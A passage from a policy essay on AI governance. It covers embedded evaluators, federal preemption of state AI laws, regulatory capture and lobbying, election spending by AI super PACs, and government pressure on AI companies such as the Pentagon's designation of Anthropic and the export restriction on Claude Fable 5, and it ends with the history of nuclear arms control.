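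An AI version of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, could hire technical staff more easily than a government department, and it would have several layers of appeal. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dominate it, whereas half a dozen companies develop most closed frontier models. If those companies funded the AI body and sat on its board, each would have a say in when its closest rivals could release a product. Members from outside the industry would need to hold a majority of board seats, and the government would need the expertise to review the body's decisions.

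*Embedded assessors* are outside evaluators who work within an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

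Embedded assessors have less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. AI companies chose their assessors and could legally decline to renew the arrangement. Redactions can also matter more than the word "narrow" suggests, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. Embedded assessors are still valuable because they can see unreleased models and talk to staff, which no American law requires companies to allow. A statute could prevent companies from ending that access.

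More assessors would also help. METR works inside both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect what outsiders believe about each. It also has to keep the trust of the companies that admit it. Several evaluators with different funders could check each other's work, if enough qualified people were available.

### State laws above a federal minimum

The Trump administration first tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, it used an executive order to direct the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. By June that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

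Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that it would not have affected laws on the use of AI, but would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Their July bill had no expiry date but covered fewer subjects: disclosure, audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office says the bill was aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. Under the bill, states could still protect children, enforce general laws and decide which AI systems their own agencies bought.

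By December this had changed. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills then proposed (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act) would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling".

One argument for preemption is democratic. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, so a strict California rule could apply in practice to people in Texas who had no vote on it. Fifty sets of audits and reports would also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer.

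But relying on a single federal regulator is risky, because it might lack staff or go easy on a company for political reasons. A state with its own law could still investigate. States can also try different rules, and New York's 72-hour deadline will soon show whether companies can report much faster than California requires. A federal minimum keeps these advantages while guaranteeing some protection in states that pass no law. Congress could limit the cost of complying with several laws by requiring states to accept the same report forms and audit evidence.

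Who enforces the law matters as well as who writes it. The July FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of the states' law but let state attorneys general sue under the Act. Most of them are elected by their state's voters, so a president could not dismiss them for suing a company the president favoured. However, the US attorney general could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits.

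## How regulation can entrench large AI companies

A law that gives officials strong powers over AI companies can still serve those companies if they influence how officials write and apply it. Opponents of AI regulation usually focus on one kind of regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But companies can also use their influence to weaken or block rules.

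### Why industries often get the rules they want

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out competitors. They tend to win such rules because a few companies share the gains, while the costs are spread across many people.

Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $10 a year each and gives five companies an extra $200 million each. Any of the companies could spend $20 million lobbying for the rule and still make a large profit from it. A customer who spent even an hour opposing it would probably lose more than $10 worth of time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market, and whom the rule may keep out, have less say than established firms.

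Officials also depend on the industry for knowledge. Dickinson points out that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have an interest in what the lawmakers decide. The advice can be accurate and still favour the company if it leaves out inconvenient facts. Independent experts would help, but von Knebel observes in a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more.

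Some people also move between government and industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A regulator who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to avoid antagonising it, even without a job offer. A long ban on such moves would reduce this temptation but also deter engineers who might otherwise spend a few years in government.

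In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why capture can be hard to recognise. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. The laws also benefited bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, by closing their legal competitors for the day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' moral argument in public, so the bootleggers profited without having to argue for anything.

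Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 a16z essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the large banks had after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The biggest banks did keep growing, but JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had already become much larger by taking over failing rivals in 2008, so their later growth is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

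A safety rule could make Anthropic richer and still prevent a catastrophe, so a company's profit from a rule doesn't show whether the rule is justified. Wei and colleagues therefore call a policy captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence helped bring it about.

Other industries might capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the fields whose interests AI threatens. People in these fields could use safety rules to keep AI out of their work, which would hurt AI companies and customers.

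### Fixed costs and exemptions

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every company. A safety framework takes about as long to write whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table shows what a compliance cost of $5 million a year would mean for companies of different sizes.

| Annual revenue | Burden without an exemption | Burden if companies below $500 million are exempt |
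|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption limits the burden on any company to 1 per cent of its revenue, but it also makes compliance costs jump at the threshold. A company with a profit margin of 20 per cent makes just under $100 million if its revenue is just under $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs revenue of $525 million to make the same profit, so it may prefer to stay below the threshold for a while. A legislature could avoid this by phasing in the duties as a company grows, perhaps starting with a short report and adding audits later.

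Companies respond to size thresholds in regulation. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that an unusually large number of firms stayed just below that size. They estimated that the laws imposed a cost on larger firms equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

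Medium-sized firms may bear the heaviest regulatory burden relative to their size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used occupational data from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of their wage bills that firms spent on regulatory work. The average was 1.34 per cent. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then fell. But the study could not count firms that were never started because of regulation.

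These studies cover ordinary businesses, and compliance is a much smaller share of costs at the AI frontier. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $5 million on compute and infrastructure in a little over an hour. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought worries about regulatory barriers to entry did not apply at all when a training run costs billions of dollars.

A challenger can often match an older model for much less than the leader spent on it. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a model that cost $1 billion in compute would cost about $28 million two years later. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 0.5 per cent to the leader's cost and 18 per cent to the challenger's. Compliance costs are therefore unlikely to determine which company leads, but they could discourage the low-cost imitators that stop leaders from charging high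 prices.

Other requirements could damage competition far more than paperwork does. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, no developer of open-weight models could comply, however much it spent. Such a law could eliminate open-weight developers as competitors even if its text never mentioned them.

### What regulation did to competition elsewhere

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018, provides some of the best evidence that regulation can favour large technology companies. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly checked more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, using software that made each visit appear to come from France. They recorded which outside companies (vendors) each site used for services such as advertising and measuring its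 audience.

A week after enforcement began, the number of links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15 per cent, and a measure of vendor concentration had risen by 17 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Concentration rose by 25 per cent in advertising. By the end of 2018 the overall increase had disappeared, but advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated than before.

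The immediate effects are more certain than the later ones. Three quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within two days around the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. Vendor use might have grown over the following months anyway, and the researchers had no good comparison group of unaffected sites. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may partly reflect weak enforcement. The study did not measure whether the large vendors raised their prices.

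Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered better products or a lower legal risk. Something similar could happen in AI even if small developers were exempt. A bank that has to justify its choice of AI model might prefer one that has passed an official audit, and an exempt developer's model would not have passed one. The high cost of training does not reduce this effect, because the effect depends on the bank's legal concerns. A government could reduce it by subsidising audits for small developers that want them.

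Rules can also increase competition. From November 2003, American mobile phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a rival. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, Park (2011) found that average prices fell by about 1 per cent on the smallest plans, 5 per cent on medium plans and 7 per cent on the largest. A similar rule could require AI companies to let customers move their stored conversations and settings to another provider. This would help rivals win customers, though they would still need to find the money for training.

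Drug regulation is a closer parallel to testing AI models before release. Until 1984, makers of many generic drugs had to repeat expensive trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act let them show instead that their product was equivalent to an already approved drug. *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 1998) reports that generics rose from 19 per cent of the prescription market in 1984 to 43 per cent in 1996. State laws and insurers also encouraged the use of generics.

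An AI regulator could not simply copy this approach, because two models with the same test scores may still behave differently. But it could set fewer requirements for a model whose abilities were already widely available, since releasing it would add little danger.

### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller also likens regulatory capture in AI to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. He argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. He adds that suppressing open models would force their users to buy from companies like Anthropic.

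California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, would hardly affect a ten-person start-up. Amodei favours rules that slow the largest developers more than their challengers, and says Anthropic objected to a lower exemption threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, and would prefer to pace AI development by limiting the very best models while letting others catch up.

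This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but it still leaves the leading companies with some advantages. A limit on the best models would take away Anthropic's lead, but it would also prevent a challenger from overtaking the company. As the models became more alike, the established companies would still have their customers, data centres and reputations. A challenger would also face the strictest tests just as it became a serious rival.

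Miller's complaint about open models is harder to answer. Open-weight developers could find the tests Amodei wants harder to pass, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Anthropic would benefit because it sells closed models. But the tests would not be capture if open models were more dangerous. Anthropic also opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, so it evidently doesn't support every rule that would hurt its rivals.

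OpenAI's position has changed more. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU AI Act. By 2026 OpenAI supported a federal body that could examine models but not block them. This looks more like a preference for mild national rules than a plan to keep out competitors through strict licensing. Safety advocates have accused Anthropic of wanting weak rules too, because of its leaked draft bill.

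### When companies want fewer rules

Stigler's reasoning also explains how an industry can block a rule that would benefit the public. Imagine a safety rule that would cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million people an average of $20. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost, but each company would have far more reason to fight the rule than any one person would have to support it.

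Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was that companies set the agenda. For example, they could present regulation as a choice between safety and beating China, or draw officials' attention to some uses of AI and away from others. In 10 interviews, experts mentioned companies' influence over academic research, which often depends on them for money or compute.

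These are informed opinions from a small group. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. One doubted that AI companies were trying to build regulatory barriers, reasoning that they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That reason is now out of date, since the leading companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding research independently of industry. These measures would help against both kinds of capture, because officials who can test a model themselves are harder to mislead about its dangers or its safety. Most of the experts doubted that making companies disclose their lobbying would be enough.

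AI companies have since spent much more on lobbying. The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

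Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Anthropic spent more even though it supports stricter oversight than OpenAI does. These totals do not show what the companies asked for.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies, their executives and investors have also paid for election campaigns through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Two networks with opposite aims spent most of it.

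Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million in donations to its super PACs. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. By April 2026, it had announced raising more than $140 million, including money raised by affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One of its affiliates is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

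Public First supports stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* put the group's spending at $23.3 million in late October. The group's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) says it has given the nonprofit $40 million in total, on condition that the money is not used to influence elections.

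This condition has less effect than it seems to. If a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, a $20 million gift for education frees it to spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action provided $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that its Democratic super PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Since the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, voters cannot tell who paid for much of the campaign for oversight.

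The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them (Fortune, 2026).

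The RAISE Act may be a better example of how companies get weaker rules. Before signing it, New York's governor persuaded legislators to reduce its penalties and reporting requirements. Leading the Future then supported the final law while spending millions against Bores, who had wanted a stronger one. Other politicians could reasonably conclude that supporting a strict AI bill might end their careers, though there is no evidence that this fear changed the law.

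Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Much of its other general election spending supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports the same pattern for the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money for a safe candidate rarely changes the result, but it can earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI laws.

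Neither Leading the Future nor Public First had obtained the federal law it wanted by December 2026. The lack of federal rules suits Leading the Future's donors better than Public First's, but the network's spending may not be the reason for it, since Congress also fails to pass many bills that have no well-funded opposition.

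## How government control of AI can concentrate power in the state

AI companies spend millions to influence the government, but the government can also pressure them. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, barred foreigners from using the company's newest models, and reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research. Congress had passed no general AI law, so officials relied on procurement law, export controls and informal requests.

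### How oversight can turn into control

Officials can most easily abuse a power to restrict AI when they also decide what it covers. "National security" is a particularly vague justification because capable AI is relevant to almost everything security agencies do. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

An appeal may also come too late. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month and has three months before a rival overtakes it. If officials order the model off the market and a court takes six months to overrule them, the company wins its case but loses the full $3 billion. The company would probably do better to give the officials what they want, even if their order is unlawful.

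Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Voters and legislators cannot object to an order they do not know about, and a company cannot tell whether officials treat its rivals better. Executive Order 14409 already has this problem because its threshold for review is classified.

Governments are also large customers, so they can pressure a company without using any regulatory power by threatening to stop buying from it. The threat is much greater if they also tell their other suppliers to stop dealing with the company.

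### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

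According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

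Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in August. But Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, mainly because companies that worked for the Pentagon would also stop being its customers.

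Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in one such operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AFPI, the think tank where Joel Thayer works, says a company should not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replied that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

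AFPI is right that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. But the Pentagon could have protected that principle by buying from another company. Forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic, even on unrelated business, looks much more like punishment.

Hegseth made the designation under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under § 3252 was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider boycott.

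On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used. The act covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that motive does not matter. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot change an installed model, it shapes each new version through training. They also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later asked Hegseth to reconsider and he had refused.

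This reasoning could apply to any AI company, since they all train new versions of their models. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Washington case also shows how slow courts can be. In April the judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed military needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude, which ended about three weeks before the ruling.

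On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

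A law on catastrophic AI risk would probably not have limited the Pentagon here, because Hegseth did not claim that Claude might cause a catastrophe. But the two rulings show how much the wording of such a law would matter. Congress wrote the older statute with foreign saboteurs in mind, and its narrow definition helped Anthropic win. Hegseth could also have used an AI law against Anthropic if it let officials block any "risk to national security," but a law limited to a few technical dangers would have been much harder to use against a critic.

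Congress could also have settled the original disagreement. A contract for "all lawful uses" allows whatever the law allows, and Amodei argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI, Anthropic would not have needed a contract to prevent it.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, which it mostly limited to vetted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. American export rules can apply inside the country because they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country.

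The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The department cited urgent security concerns, while Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a cybersecurity risk in the models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic added new safeguards, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

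The danger may have been real, and the restriction lasted only 18 days. But Anthropic had no public standard for judging in advance whether a model would be too dangerous to export. A company would also struggle to challenge such an order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind American export licensing, exempts these decisions from the usual procedure for judicial review, though a company could still bring constitutional claims.

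Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have provided some of this, but its provisional orders could have lasted 45 days, two and a half times as long as the actual restriction. The government could also have bypassed the act by using export controls and citing foreign access. The act might not have covered Fable 5, since Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the act's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. So this version would mostly have given officials an additional power. To limit officials' power, Congress would also need to change export law, for instance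 by requiring written reasons and an early expiry date for restrictions.

### The National Security Agency and cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the American government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. A secret weakness in widely used encryption is therefore a threat to the communications the agency protects, but it could also help the agency intercept foreign ones.

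*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether they all did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

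The government warned the public on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current encryption. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The companies announced no pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause.

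If the agency did make the request, it had a good reason, because publishing the methods before banks and governments had switched to safer encryption would have helped criminals and spies. But a request is harder to challenge than an order, because there is no legal decision to appeal. A company can refuse, but it may not feel free to if it has recently lost access to military contractors and had its newest models shut down.

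The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) raises the concern that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. VandeHei approves of the cooperation but reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Neither the public nor the companies' rivals can judge whether those decisions were justified.

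The SAFE AI Act would have strengthened the government's position by letting officials order limits on the growth of capabilities instead of asking for them, though a formal order would at least have left a record. The July FRONTIER Act would have let companies sue over some informal pressure, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the NSA probably wouldn't sue. Congress could instead require officials to report every such request to one of its committees, in confidence if necessary, which would not depend on a company's willingness to complain.

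### A single national AI project

Governments would have far more control over AI if they merged the leading companies into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI with general human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

One argument for merging AI companies into a single government project is security. If spies had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each of five companies' model weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41 per cent. For a single project with the same defences, it would be 10 per cent. But spies would concentrate their efforts on that project, and one successful theft would give them the country's best work. A government could also make several companies meet strict security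 standards without merging them.

A merger would also end the race between American companies, though not the race with China. Suppose there are four American teams and one Chinese team, every team knows how capable the others are, and any team can make up for a lack of capability by dropping its precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is then 83 per cent. Merging the American teams leaves two competitors and reduces that chance to 67 per cent. The merged project would still have a strong incentive to drop precautions, and it could alarm China into moving faster.

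The main objection is that the project would have no domestic rival. Today, one company's researchers can test another's models, and an employee who objects to a dangerous decision can move to a competitor. Journalists and legislators can ask one developer whether another's claims are plausible. In a single project, all the leading experts would work for the same employer, and if it classified their work, they might risk prison by speaking publicly. The head of state would also control both the best AI and the army, which would make several of the routes to a coup easier.

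An independent board and inspectors from Congress could oversee a single government AI project, but they would not have AI as capable as the project's. The project would also be hard to undo, because the government would have to recreate competitors after one organisation had held all the compute, staff and secrets for years. Unless theft or racing threatens an imminent disaster, security standards and testing for several companies look much safer.

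Officials could get a similar result by directing private companies instead of nationalising them. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic was a step towards this kind of control.

### Contracts and subsidies

States and companies can also become more closely tied over time. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the AI industry depends on government support even though many of the industry's leaders profess libertarian ideals. It says OpenAI, Oracle and Meta have sought lasting relationships with the Trump administration to build data centres and increase their market shares, and that exclusive land and procurement deals keep power concentrated in a few firms.

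A government that relies on a company's models for intelligence and military planning will hesitate to investigate it or withdraw its products. The company will also hesitate to refuse a request from an agency that supplies its land and buys its services. Neither would be a reliable check on the other, though both might still look independent.

The dispute with Anthropic shows that this process can reverse. It also shows that dependence can continue during an open conflict, since the government held talks with Anthropic about using Mythos while defending the designation in court. Open bidding and published contract terms would let competitors and legislators see what each side had promised.

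### Limits on the government's own AI

Most AI bills restrict companies. Proposals to restrict the government have made less progress, and existing law covers them only in part.

| Proposed limit | Closest existing law or rule |
|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers of government AI | US law generally requires competition for contracts, but an agency can still choose a single winner |
| Nobody able to direct enough military AI for a coup | No law known |
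| Autonomous weapons that answer to courts | No law known. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the department can change it |
| No autonomous weapons used at home | No general US ban. North Dakota bars police from using drones with lethal weapons |
| No bulk purchases of personal data to avoid needing a warrant | Montana restricted them in 2025. The US House passed a federal bill in 2024, but the Senate did not |
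| Technical experts who work for the legislature | Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990. The US Congress closed its own in 1995 |

The EU AI Act also bans some government uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and restricts live facial recognition by police. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which pose many of the greatest dangers.

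Having several suppliers would help the government find hidden loyalties and avoid depending on one company, but it would do less to prevent abuse by the government itself. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. When one company refuses an improper use, officials can go to another, so the limits need to be in a law that binds officials whichever company they choose.

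Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to court orders and legislation. A switch would let judges disable the weapons even if a president ignored their rulings. But an enemy might find a way to use the switch in a war, and a court could take too long to act during a coup. Dividing command of the weapons in advance would avoid relying on a judge to act in time, though it could slow the response to an attack.

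A ban on using autonomous weapons at home would sacrifice much less military capability, because armies could still use them against foreign enemies. The United States already restricts the use of soldiers as police under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, but the Insurrection Act contains broad exceptions. A ban on autonomous weapons would need to close those exceptions and cover the police as well.

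American agencies can buy personal data from brokers, including records they might otherwise need a warrant for. Until recently they lacked the staff to study everyone's data closely, but AI can search it for patterns in the lives of millions of people. Amodei wants to end these purchases. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government have access to AI as capable as what the government uses against them, though this would be hard to arrange when officials use a classified model.

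All these limits depend on somebody noticing when officials break them. If a congressional committee learned of the NSA's request to AI companies but had no experts of its own, it would have to ask the NSA whether the request made sense. Congress could regain its own experts by again funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which it has not formally abolished.

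## How nuclear weapons were brought under control, and who gained power

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted to hand the technology to an international agency. Their plan failed, and over the next 25 years governments settled on an arrangement in which a few states keep nuclear weapons and inspectors check that most of the others are not building any.

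### An international owner for uranium

The same material can fuel a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant has to judge what its owners intend. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written for the US State Department, concluded that inspections alone would not work. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

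*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and only it could do work with military uses, such as making plutonium. Countries could still run power stations, which the authority would fuel, license and inspect. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because if no country could lawfully mine uranium, any secret mine an inspector found would be a violation whatever its purpose.

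The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. Part of the scheme relied on the mistaken belief that the authority could supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible.

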